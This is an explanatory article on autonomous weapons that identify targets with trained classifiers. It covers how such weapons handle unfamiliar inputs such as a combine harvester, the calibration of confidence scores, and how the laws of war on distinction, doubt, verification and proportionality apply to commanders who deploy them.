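# Autonomous weapons, civilians and machine uncertainty about unfamiliar targets

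## Autonomous weapons, target recognition and unseen inputs

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention in those steps. A person decides to launch it or switch it on, but what it then strikes depends on its sensors, its software and what is in front of it. The laws of war permit attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not on civilians or civilian objects (the rule of distinction), so the weapon has to separate lawful targets from everything else it detects. Some newer weapons do this with a classifier, a program that learns from examples to assign each sensor input to one of a fixed set of categories. War zones contain many things that no set of examples includes, and a classifier will often assign them to one of its categories anyway.

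### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has a widely shared definition of autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines a weapon as autonomous if it applies force in response to sensor measurements (heat, light, movement, shape, radio signals) that match a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. States have spent years in Geneva drafting their own characterization.

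A landmine meets that test, as do the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. So do some loitering munitions, a cross between a missile and a drone, which can search an area for an enemy radar and dive on it. None of these needs artificial intelligence. An air defence gun can follow a rule that a programmer wrote out in full, such as to fire if an object is moving within a certain range of speeds and on a certain kind of trajectory. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition.

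A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person watching the video chooses the target and decides to fire, though software may handle the flying. A drone is also not autonomous if it only steers itself over the last stretch towards a vehicle that its operator has already chosen. Until recently, drones mostly used machine vision for this final approach, according to a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си* ("A Russian drone with artificial intelligence chose its own target"). Software that sifts surveillance data and recommends targets to military staff also falls outside the definition, since people still decide on each attack. The technical difference is small, and the ICRC warned in 2019 that a software upgrade alone might make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous.

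An autonomous weapon is still autonomous if a commander can turn it off. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within its sector. The gun has an off switch, but while it is on, it selects and engages targets by itself, faster than any supervisor could follow.

### One engagement from activation to attack

Suppose engineers have built a drone to hunt tanks, with a camera and a classifier whose only categories are tank, lorry and bus. The numbers below are invented, but the sequence is typical.

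1. A person loads the target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as marking a target. The same person sets a search area and a time limit, and launches the drone.
2. The camera turns the scene below into a grid of numbers, several for each point of the image. The classifier receives these numbers and nothing else.
3. The classifier computes a score for each category on its list: tank 0.93, lorry 0.05, bus 0.02.
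4. The highest score decides the answer, "tank", and 0.93 becomes its confidence score, the number between 0 and 1 that a classifier attaches to its answer.
5. The software compares 0.93 with a threshold that people fixed beforehand, say 0.90. Because the score is higher, the drone attacks. With a score of 0.80 it would have gone on searching.

Raising the threshold makes the drone attack fewer things that are not tanks, but it also makes the drone skip more tanks.

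A confidence score of 0.93 means a 93 per cent chance of being right only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match how often its answers are correct. About 93 of every 100 answers with this score would then be correct. Developers can check this only on images whose correct answers they already know. The ICRC illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car whose software reports "89% stop sign". If 89 is too low and the figure should be 99.9, it is unclear how anyone could be certain of having reached it, since the figure is always an estimate.

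This chain can fail at any point. The ICRC lists a target profile that does not match the legal definition of a military objective, a sensor that misses relevant information, software that performs badly, and a strike that lands in the wrong place. A classifier can fail on an unfamiliar object even when every other part of the weapon works correctly.

The person who launches an autonomous drone knows the target profile, the area and the time limit, but not which object will trigger the attack, or where in the area or when it will happen. The user of an ordinary guided missile chooses all three at launch, even if the missile then takes a while to arrive. Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert known as Flash, said in an interview reported by Gwara Media that an operator can send an autonomous drone off in a direction with a kind of object to look for, such as the first warehouse it reaches,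 and no concrete target. Ukrainian officers and drone experts believe roughly this happened in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians. In their reconstruction, which 24 Chasa relays from the New York Times, an operator programmed the drone to reach a certain area, and its software then selected the exact target, perhaps propane tanks at a petrol station.

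### Training data and the fixed list

A classifier learns what a tank looks like from examples, not from a written description. In the most common method, people build the training data by collecting thousands of images and labelling each one with what it shows. The program predicts a label for each image, compares it with the correct one, adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error, and repeats this until most of its predictions match. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, the categories in self-targeting drones are typically as broad as "military truck" or "person".

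Developers hold back part of the collection for testing. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the usual practice as a random split. Because the split is random, the test images resemble the training images. A high score shows that the classifier has learned the collection, but not that it will work for a place, a season or an enemy that the collection leaves out. The ICRC gives the example of a program trained on pictures of cats on chairs, which may recognise cats only when they sit on chairs, or may mistake an empty chair for a cat. A classifier could make the same sort of mistake about tanks if every tank in its training set stood on the same proving ground.

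If the drone with three categories flies over a combine harvester, the usual design still scores it as a tank, lorry or bus. The three scores must add up to 1, so one of them comes out on top, and no result corresponds to "none of these". Some programs score each category separately, which allows all the scores to be low, but whether they are low for a harvester again depends on what the program learned in training. Developers can also add a category for everything else, as in a program that sorts images into cat, dog or neither. This helps with the kinds of "neither" shown in the training images, but nobody can collect examples of everything that is not a tank.

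The alternative is abstention, in which the classifier assigns no category. In a weapon, that would mean withholding fire or referring the decision to a person. Engineers have to build this option in. The threshold in the example is a crude version of it. If the harvester scores 0.45 for tank, 0.35 for lorry and 0.20 for bus, the drone flies on. But this protects the farmer only if unfamiliar objects produce low, spread-out scores, because the drone would treat a harvester that scores 0.93 for tank as a tank.

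### Unseen inputs

An unseen input, which technical papers call out-of-distribution, comes from a region of possible inputs that the training data did not cover. An image does not count as unseen just because no identical image exists, which is true of almost every image a weapon records. For example, another photograph of a common tank, in ordinary light and from a usual angle, is not an unseen input.

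The harvester is the plainest case, a new kind of object for which the list has no right answer.

A familiar object may also appear in new conditions. Snow may cover a tank, fire may have burnt off its paint, or a drone may approach it from an angle missing from the training photographs. The classifier has a correct label for the tank, but it may still fail to apply it or apply it to something else. Colijn and Podar point out that the surroundings drift further from the training data the longer a conflict lasts, and that armies change their uniforms. Opponents also cause such changes on purpose. Researchers have put small stickers on a stop sign to make the image recognition of self-driving cars mistake it for a speed-limit sign, and the ICRC expects anyone who fields an autonomous weapon to face an adversary who constantly tries such tricks.

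The hardest case is a familiar person or object whose legal status has changed. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target but wears the same uniform as a minute earlier. The ICRC observes that, in sensor data, laying down a weapon and raising one's hands can look much like getting ready to shoulder a weapon and fire. There is also no single agreed sign of surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A wounded soldier may lie still, or gesture incoherently from pain. Objects change status too. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried troops for a time and then returned to civilian service before the strike.

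The bus is an unseen input only in a loose sense. Its image may closely resemble the training data, and the system may correctly label it "bus" with justified confidence. But the training data did not cover the bus's history, which no camera records. Even a good test for unusual images would therefore have no reason to flag it. This is one reason the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks, whose status seldom depends on their recent use.

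### Why the weapon may be uncertain

Two sources of doubt can lie behind a poor answer, and they call for different remedies.

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which of the models that fit the training data is right. If every tank in the training images has tracks and a turret, and no other vehicle has either, one classifier could rely on the tracks and another on the turret, and both would score perfectly in testing. They would disagree about a tracked excavator, which has no turret, and the training data can't show which is right. More data reduces this kind of uncertainty, and in this case a few hundred labelled images of excavators would be enough to resolve it.

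Data uncertainty remains with any amount of training data, because the input itself is ambiguous. At long range, a heat sensor may show a vehicle as a warm smudge a few pixels wide, and a lorry full of ammunition may look the same as a lorry full of refugees. A million more labelled images would only improve the classifier's estimate of how often each occurs. Telling them apart requires another sensor or a closer look. Without either, the weapon has to hold fire.

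A single confidence score does not distinguish the two. Worse, a classifier can label the excavator with very high confidence even though an equally well-tested classifier would label it differently. That disagreement is the source of the doubt, and a weapon that carries only one classifier cannot detect it.

### Reliability and predictability

People who defend or criticise autonomous weapons often argue about how accurate they are. The ICRC separates this question into reliability, which is how rarely a system fails under stated conditions, and predictability, which is how well people can foresee what it will do in a particular circumstance. A landmine that goes off every time enough weight presses on it is highly reliable, but its consequences are unpredictable because the soldier who buries it cannot know who will step on it, or when. An artillery shell that fails to explode one time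 in five because of a bad fuse would be unreliable but otherwise predictable, since the gunners can foresee where it will land and what it will do if it explodes.

The ICRC also distinguishes between foreseeing a weapon's process and foreseeing its outcome. People can at least foresee a landmine's process (weight, then explosion), though not its outcome. With a trained classifier, they may not be able to foresee even the process, since its developers often cannot say which features of an image produced an answer. If a classifier gets 99 per cent of its test images right, that figure measures its reliability on those images. It does not establish what the weapon will do about one burnt-out school bus in the snow. More testing cannot close the gap entirely because, as the ICRC notes, testers cannot try every possible input, or even know what share of the possible outputs they have tried.

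People can reduce the range of things a weapon may encounter by limiting its targets, its surroundings and how long it operates. Armed forces have mostly done so. The ICRC says they generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians and under the supervision of an operator who can intervene. But in August 2026, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told reporters that armed forces now use these weapons "in broader environments", with more risk to civilians (Al-Monitor, 2026).

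A weapon used in places its training data didn't cover will sooner or later act on an answer unsupported by relevant experience. The obvious response is to withhold fire, but the weapon can do that only if it detects that the input is unfamiliar. It can ask a person only if it has a working communications link and enough time. Ukrainian specialists who examined the V2U, a Russian attack drone, found none of the communication parts that an operator would need to control it, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. When a weapon can neither withhold fire nor ask a person, the remaining safeguard is the decision about where to send it, and whoever makes that decision has to guess what the training data left out.

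## What the law requires when a target's status is uncertain

The law of targeting applies to the people who decide where to send an autonomous weapon. Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States has not. Many of its rules also bind every state as customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do because they consider it legally required. The drafters had in mind human attackers, who often have to act on partial information. They told attackers how to respond to doubt but did not specify how much doubt should prevent an attack.

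### The rules in the order an attacker meets them

Suppose a commander is about to send the drone with three categories (tank, lorry and bus) over farmland, where it may come across a combine harvester.

Under Article 48, the commander must follow the rule of distinction at all times. Article 52(2) sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature. A harvester would meet it only if, say, the enemy used it to tow guns. Both articles reflect customary law. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) points out that the United States accepts the definition, although its naval handbook extends it to objects that sustain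 a war effort, such as oil exports.

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether a house, a school or another object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is helping the enemy's military action must presume that it is not. Read closely, Article 52(3) is about how the enemy uses an object, so it fits a farmhouse that may contain a command post better than a shape that may be either a tank or a harvester. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, consider it self-evident that doubt can also bar an attack on other kinds of object.

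These two presumptions are less settled as customary law than the other rules. Lawyers generally treat the presumption for persons as custom. The Tallinn Manual, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, reports that its experts could not agree whether any presumption applies to objects. A similar manual on air and missile warfare presumes civilian status for persons but not specifically for objects, while NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine did the reverse.

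Article 57(2) then requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides verification into four steps:

1. Gather information about the target.
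2. Assess how reliable that information is.
3. Decide whether the target is legally a military objective.
4. Confirm that the thing about to be hit is the thing that the first three steps were about.

With the drone, the commander completes the legal step before launch by deciding that enemy tanks are military objectives. The rest happens in flight, where the camera gathers the information, the confidence score is used in place of an assessment of reliability, and the classifier's output determines whether a particular object is one of the tanks. When the drone is over the harvester, these steps all depend on software whose training data included no harvesters.

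The duty to verify a target continues until the strike. Article 57(2) also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If the drone has no communications link, compliance then depends on its software, which will call off the attack only if the score falls below the threshold. The duties in Article 57 are also customary international law.

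Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not aimed at a specific military objective and those using weapons that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that an autonomous weapon is unlawful in itself only if, given its intended use, it could not be used discriminately in any circumstances. Under this test, a crude tank-hunting drone meant for empty desert would not be unlawful in itself, provided it can be confined there. Sending the same drone over a market town could still be an indiscriminate attack. So could using a weapon that can distinguish military from civilian aircraft, if the sensors it needs to do so are switched off.

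Article 51(5)(b), the rule of proportionality, prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule permits some harm to bystanders near a tank, but it does not permit anyone to target a harvester. It is also hard to apply before launch. Charles Trumbull, in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), imagines a weapon that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours. The commander doesn't know whether it will find its tank in an open field or on a city street.

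Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that people could program a ceiling on civilian deaths for each type of target, and think one civilian death per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot itself judge how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The weapon would have to consult a person, or break off its attack whenever it detected civilians nearby, which would make it much less useful.

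Article 41 protects anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot fight because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It applies when the attacker recognises, or should recognise, that a person is out of the fight, so an attack can break the rule even if nobody noticed. The ICRC lists this protection as customary law, along with proportionality and the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

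### How much doubt bars an attack

Few lawyers read the treaty literally, which would bar an attack whenever there was any doubt at all. The ICRC's commentary comes closest to that reading, since it would have attackers request more information even if the doubt is slight. Critics answer that slight doubt is almost always present, especially where fighters hide among civilians. At the other extreme, nobody seems to defend attacks based on speculation. Sari finds that states have taken various positions between the two.

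| State | What its manual or doctrine asks for |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Civilian treatment only where there is "substantial doubt" |
| Norway | A target that is more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is a military objective |
| United States | An honest belief, held in good faith, that goes beyond speculation |

The British manual adds that the rule of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. That duty matters less for a drone, because it has no crew at risk if it holds fire, but it could still matter if the suspected tank is shelling soldiers nearby.

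The United States changed its position in July 2023, when the Defense Department revised its *Law of War Manual*. The 2016 edition had denied that the presumptions of civilian status were customary international law, a position Schmitt and Schauss considered wrong. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Being male and of military age is not enough. The manual still gives no figure for how strong the indication must be. American forces have sometimes worked under much stricter orders. A 2013 policy required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, but this was policy, and other commanders were not legally bound to follow it.

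Under the manual on air and missile warfare, doubt rules out an attack if it would cause a reasonable attacker in the same or similar circumstances to hold fire. Schmitt and Thurnher adapt this test to autonomous weapons. In their version, a weapon should not attack if a reasonable person with all the information it has from its sensors and other sources would not attack.

The harvester is an easy case under this test. A person who saw the drone's images would notice that the vehicle looked nothing like a tank and would hold fire, even if the classifier scored it 0.93. But the test works best after the event, when a court or an investigator can look at the images. It doesn't provide a way to design a drone that holds fire where a reasonable person would.

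#### Sliding standards

Several scholars think it is a mistake to look for one threshold. They would let the required certainty vary with what is at stake.

Schmitt and Schauss summarise a proposal by Geoffrey Corn that borrows from American constitutional law, which requires stronger grounds for more intrusive searches. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack ordinary enemy soldiers and equipment. Attacking an object normally used by civilians would require probable cause, and attacking a civilian for taking part in the fighting would require evidence that they are more likely than not doing so. For unconventional targets away from active hostilities, Corn would require something close to clear and convincing proof. This approach works when the attacker at least knows what kind of thing is in view. If a classifier mistakes a harvester for a tank, it also puts the harvester in the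 category that requires the least evidence. The attack would then need only reasonable suspicion, when the probable cause standard might have caught the error.

Adil Haque requires at least a reasonable belief that the target is lawful, and he raises this standard steeply as the target's military value falls, because he holds that killing an innocent person is worse than sparing a dangerous one. For him, a belief is reasonable only if the evidence that the target is lawful clearly outweighs the evidence that it is not, and there is enough reliable evidence to justify any belief at all. An object unlike anything in the training data fails the second condition, because there is hardly any evidence to weigh. A single confidence score does not show this. The system could still score the object 0.93 for tank and 0.05 for lorry, which looks like strong evidence for a tank.

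Schmitt and Schauss express their own proposal as an inequality. In simplified notation, an attack is lawful if

A × p > H × q

where A is the value of the military effect, p is the probability of achieving it, H is the harm done if the target turns out to be civilian, and q is the probability of that harm. They break both probabilities down further. To achieve the effect, the attacker must identify the target correctly, the strike must destroy it, and its destruction must have the desired effect, so p is the product of three probabilities. The harm requires a wrong identification and a strike that works, so q is the product of two.

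Now assume that the strike always destroys what it hits, that destroying a tank always has the desired effect, and that the object is either a tank or civilian. If t is the probability that it is a tank, then p is t and q is 1 − t. The inequality becomes

t > H / (A + H)

If the harm would be nine times as weighty as the military gain, t must exceed 0.9, which is also the threshold set for the drone. If the gain would be four times as weighty as the harm, t only has to exceed 0.2, so an attacker could strike something that was probably civilian. Norway's manual and Haque's minimum would both forbid this.

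Schmitt and Schauss offer their formulas as an aid to thinking and warn against applying them mechanically. That warning is hard to follow in an autonomous weapon, whose software has to compare a number with a threshold. The software will use its confidence score in place of t, and for an unseen input the two can differ widely. Suppose that, in this farming district, only two in ten of the objects that score 0.93 are tanks. If the harm is nine times as weighty as the gain, the left side of the inequality is 0.2A and the right side is 7.2A. The attack is far from lawful on this standard, but the drone goes ahead because it uses 0.93 for t.

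### What engineers can take from a rule without a number

No treaty sets a maximum error rate, and the drafting history helps explain why. One version of the ICRC's 1973 draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified military objectives. Britain objected that this was an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the conference instead required attackers to do what was feasible. The resulting duty concerns attackers' conduct, so they can fulfil it even if an attack goes wrong. Trumbull likewise writes that the law requires reasonable assessments in good faith, rather than imposing strict liability for civilian harm in general.

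A single permitted error rate would also have different consequences in different places. Suppose a drone recognises 95 of every 100 tanks and mistakes one of every 100 civilian vehicles for a tank. If it came across every vehicle in an area with 100 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, it would on average attack 95 tanks and 0.1 civilian vehicles. In an area with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would attack 9.5 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles. Fewer than half of its attacks in the second area would be on tanks, so it would not meet even the Norwegian standard there.

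Reaching a benchmark therefore cannot make a weapon lawful, but engineers can give commanders the information they need to decide whether a particular use is lawful, starting with separate error rates for different objects, seasons and types of terrain. A single overall figure can conceal high error rates for particular objects. Trumbull's hypothetical drone, for example, recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle.

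Engineers can also leave the threshold adjustable. Schmitt and Thurnher would let commanders set it before launch, or during the mission if, for instance, they received reports of displaced civilians in the area. If the threshold is fixed, commanders may use the weapon only where that level of doubt is reasonable. Choosing the threshold is partly a legal decision, because it involves deciding how many civilian objects people are willing to hit to destroy one more tank, so programmers should not have to make it alone.

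Schmitt and Thurnher read the duty to verify as requiring full use of any sensor, on the weapon or elsewhere, that would make identification more reliable. If commanders could feasibly send another aircraft to look at the area first, they must do so. A manufacturer does not breach Article 57 by leaving out a useful sensor, but the omission reduces the number of places where anyone can lawfully use the weapon.

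None of this gives an error rate for unseen inputs, because testers cannot measure errors on objects nobody thought to photograph. A list of what they did not test may be the most useful thing they can give a commander.

### Recognising a tank and judging a person

Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that in wars between regular armies, much of telling lawful targets from unlawful ones can be a fairly simple matter of recognising objects. A tank is a lawful target by its nature, and it is recognisable by its shape and heat. But Wood accepts that some anti-tank weapons, which search for particular sounds or ground vibrations, may attack construction or farm machinery by mistake.

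How often this happens depends partly on how directly the sensor measures the feature that makes the target lawful. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy, a loitering munition, looks for the signals of enemy air defence radars, and those signals define the target. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb with trained image recognition, compares its camera image with learned features that only stand in for the legally relevant ones. Unfamiliar inputs are more dangerous with this second type of weapon, because an object can have the learned features without being a military objective.

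People in uniform resemble tanks in this respect, since the uniform marks them as combatants. Whether someone without a uniform may lawfully be attacked depends on what group they belong to or what they are doing. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of someone digging a hole beside a road, who may be planting a bomb. In another example, an armed man walks towards an insurgent camp. He may belong to the group, or he may carry the gun because the area is lawless.

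A classifier could correctly label these men "person digging" and "person with rifle", with justified confidence, without settling whether they may lawfully be attacked. This is data uncertainty, because the bomber and the innocent man look the same from above. Only other information, such as where the man came from or what he put in the hole, can reduce it. Lawyers also disagree about the rules. The ICRC says members of an armed group can be targeted at all times only if they have a continuous combat function, while Schmitt and Schauss would allow attacks on any member. People who label training images would therefore have to take sides in this dispute before they could mark the group's cook as a lawful target or a civilian.

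Wood proposes holding fire until a person does something visibly hostile, such as aiming a weapon at soldiers or civilians. Lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone may also be taking a direct part in hostilities, but a cautious program would treat them as civilians until there was conclusive evidence of their participation. This approach spares some lawful targets, but it relies on judging objects and movements, which software has a better chance of doing correctly. Unfamiliar inputs remain a problem, because a classifier trained without examples of farmers shouldering long-handled tools may mistake a farmer doing this for a person aiming a rifle.

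Wood argues that the law on surrender does not require anyone to read minds. Soldiers must clearly express their intention to surrender, usually by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, and Wood says machines can reliably recognise such patterns. But the ICRC observes that surrendering and preparing to fire can look alike in sensor data, which counts against Wood's claim for at least some sensors. Software may also fail to recognise a legally valid surrender. A soldier with one arm in a sling may drop his rifle and raise the other arm, and any human enemy would understand him. He has met the requirements of Article 41 and remains protected, even if the software was trained only on people with both hands up.

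Wood points out that the law holds an infantryman in a trench, who can see and hear wounded soldiers, to a higher standard than a pilot passing at high speed. An autonomous weapon's duties would likewise depend on its sensors and its distance from the fighting. By this reasoning, a weapon with poor sensors could lawfully fire on wounded soldiers whom a better one would have to spare. Where civilians are also at risk, Article 57 at least prevents commanders from choosing the weapon with poor sensors for convenience, since they must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm when they choose weapons.

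### Whether such weapons can comply

Critics have long argued that machines cannot meet these rules. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons could not meet legal standards and called for a ban. Wood lists the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the lawyer Elliot Winter among those who doubt that machines can detect the subtle cues that distinguish civilians from combatants, or fighters from people trying to surrender. Winter does not seem to doubt every kind of machine recognition, since Wood also cites him to support the claim that machines can recognise uniforms. Wood also quotes the criticism that telling combatants from noncombatants often requires judging their mental states.

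This argument is strong for the man digging by the road but much weaker for the harvester, which has no intentions to misread. A machine that understood human motives perfectly could still mistake a harvester for a tank. Nor would a machine need to understand motives to attack warships safely when they are far from civilian shipping. If the concern is unfamiliar inputs, the risk depends on how much variety the weapon will meet, and people generally vary more than warships do.

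Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the critics demand more of machines than the law requires of people. The standard for both is reasonableness, and armed forces already fire missiles at aircraft that no pilot can see. They also argue that a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants could still be lawful in places without civilians. This second argument holds up well for unfamiliar inputs, because the classifier cannot mistake a civilian or civilian object for a target if there are none in the area. But the commander must know that the area is free of both and will remain so. Schmitt and Thurnher note that few places are always free of civilians, so the weapon would need limits on time as well as on area.

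Their suggestions for measuring doubt are less convincing here. They imagine sensors that detect when a target is small enough to be a child, which would lower the estimated probability that it is a combatant. Engineers can add rules like this only for dangers they foresee, and they often don't foresee unfamiliar inputs.

Wood goes further and argues that the critics have misunderstood the rule of distinction, which binds the people who carry out attacks rather than their weapons. A rifle or a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian either, and nobody considers it unlawful for that reason. On Wood's account, a weapon's limitations reduce the range of situations in which people can lawfully use it.

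Wood defends this with a hypothetical city command centre where five to ten civilians work. He assumes that the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the commander is attacking the command centre in both cases, so if the bomb is lawful, the drone is too. He concludes that the commander must choose the drone because it kills fewer civilians.

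The argument depends on two features of the example that are missing when the input is unseen. First, the civilians are inside a military objective, so their deaths are arguably incidental to an attack on it. A farmer whose harvester the drone mistakes for a tank may be miles from any military objective, and his death would then not be incidental to an attack on one. Second, the commander knows about the mops and can estimate the deaths in advance. Wood says that combatants must be able to make reasonable and defensible assessments of what a deployment is likely to do. Nobody has such an assessment for an unseen input. His main point still holds, because the legal fault lies with the person who used the weapon there. But a commander who cannot predict how a weapon will behave in a place therefore has a reason not to send it there.

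Sari and the ICRC disagree about when legal assessments must be finished. The ICRC holds that people must make all of them and, because nobody intervenes after activation, must assess every strike the weapon might carry out before activating it. It therefore wants to limit the weapon's targets, area and duration. Sari objects that nobody can verify a particular target before the weapon has found one. If only people were allowed to make legal assessments, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari concludes that a machine may carry out part of the verification after launch. In some circumstances it may even carry out all four steps, if it can verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. Other things being equal, people must be involved if they could feasibly verify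 the target with more confidence.

One objection is that "doubt" in Articles 50 and 52 means human doubt, which software cannot have. Sari answers that the rule does not specify who must apply it. A weapon that withholds fire whenever its confidence falls below a reasonable level treats the object as civilian, which is all the presumption requires. This is persuasive for the lorry in fog that scores 0.55, but not for the harvester that scores 0.93, because a score that high never triggers the presumption. Sari's argument therefore shows that the law allows a machine to apply the rule of doubt. Whether a given machine can do so is an empirical question that depends on how its scores behave on inputs unlike its training data.

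### An honest mistake of fact

During the Second World War, the German general Lothar Rendulic laid waste to part of northern Norway because he wrongly expected Soviet troops to pursue him. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over this destruction in 1948 because he had acted on the situation as it honestly appeared to him. Lawyers derive the Rendulic rule from this case, under which a court judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time.

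Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the mental element of the crime. The crime of attacking civilians requires an intention to direct the attack at them, and a commander who expected a drone to strike only tanks may lack that intention. The commander's state could still have breached its duty to take feasible precautions, which does not depend on anyone's criminal guilt.

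The commander's mistake would be less obvious. A soldier who shoots at a harvester in the dark believes it is a tank. The commander who launched the drone never saw the harvester and had no belief about it. His beliefs were about how the weapon performs and what was in the area.

If testers had tried the classifier on farm machinery and found no errors, he could reasonably believe that harvesters were safe. If that belief proved wrong, he would have made a mistake of fact, much as the soldier did. But if the test report shows that nobody tried farm machinery, and he still sends the drone over farmland at harvest time, he can't claim he reasonably believed it would recognise a harvester, because he knew he had no information either way. He could still argue that he expected no harvesters to be there, perhaps because reconnaissance that morning had found the fields empty. Not having read the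 report wouldn't help him, because it was reasonably available.

Courts have not accepted bare claims that a target might have been military. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In Dragomir Milošević's case, the appeals judges refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place. That ruling would count against a commander whose only defence was that he had launched a drone into a combat zone. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein considers a nonchalant state of mind the key to finding that an attack was indiscriminate. A commander who knew about a relevant gap in the drone's testing and launched it anyway could fit that description.

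All these judgments concern people who chose their own targets, so we can only infer how a court would treat a classifier's error. Knowing that some inputs are untested probably would not defeat the defence, since this is true of every classifier and the law does not demand certainty. It should matter much more whether the known gaps include things the commander could expect to find in the area. The defence also becomes weaker as the weapon is used and its errors are reported. Once headquarters has received a report that a drone attacked a harvester, the next commander who sends the same software over farmland can hardly call another such attack a mistake.

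## How a classifier treats an object unlike its training data

Writing for the Lieber Institute, Trumbull described an imaginary drone that, in testing, recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes 10 per cent of school buses for armoured vehicles. The seriousness of this error depends partly on how many buses are in the area.

Suppose the drone comes across 10 armoured vehicles and 20 school buses. On average, it will identify 9.9 of the armoured vehicles and 2 of the buses as targets, so buses will make up about 17 per cent of its identifications (2 out of 11.9). If there are 200 buses instead, it will identify 20 of them as targets, and the share rises to about 67 per cent (20 out of 29.9). In that case, an operator who knows only that the drone has identified a target should expect it to be a bus.

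Trumbull suggests flying the drone at night and programming it to stay at least 500 feet from any school. It could still mistake a bus for a target, but there would probably be no children on board. The buses usually park at schools overnight, so the drone would also encounter fewer of them. If 190 of the 200 buses were parked outside schools, it would encounter only 10, and buses would make up about 9 per cent of its identifications.

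These remedies work because testing exposed the error. Testers showed the classifier pictures of buses and counted how often it got them wrong. That count applies only to conditions like those of the test. If the testers used daytime images, they don't know whether the drone also misclassifies one bus in ten at night, which is when Trumbull would fly it.

Finding such errors is laborious because a person has to inspect many images and work out what the failures have in common. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) examines whether vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, can help by grouping the failures of military vehicle classifiers according to what the images show. This is difficult because the models have learned from few military images, and those available for testing are often of poor quality and cover a narrow range of environments. Such a tool might show that most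 of a drone's mistakes involve buses, but only if the test images include buses.

### An object that no test included

Suppose the drone flies over farmland and finds a combine harvester, which appeared in neither the training images nor the test images. The 99 per cent and 10 per cent figures apply to other vehicles, so there is no error rate for harvesters. If testers had shown the classifier 30 typical harvesters and it had made no mistakes, they could be 95 per cent confident that it misclassifies fewer than about one in ten. After 300 without a mistake, the limit would be about one in a hundred. With no harvesters tested, they cannot rule out any error rate from zero to 100 per cent.

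Developers cannot avoid this by collecting every possible image. *Classification at the Accuracy Limit* (2022) calculates that there are about 10^4,993,726 possible black-and-white images at the resolution of a high-definition screen, and points out that training sets contain only a tiny, pre-selected fraction of the possible images. Nearly all the rest would look like noise to a person, and a camera would seldom record them, although the paper suggests that a sensor might produce an untypical image in a snowstorm. Even the recognisable scenes are far too numerous to photograph.

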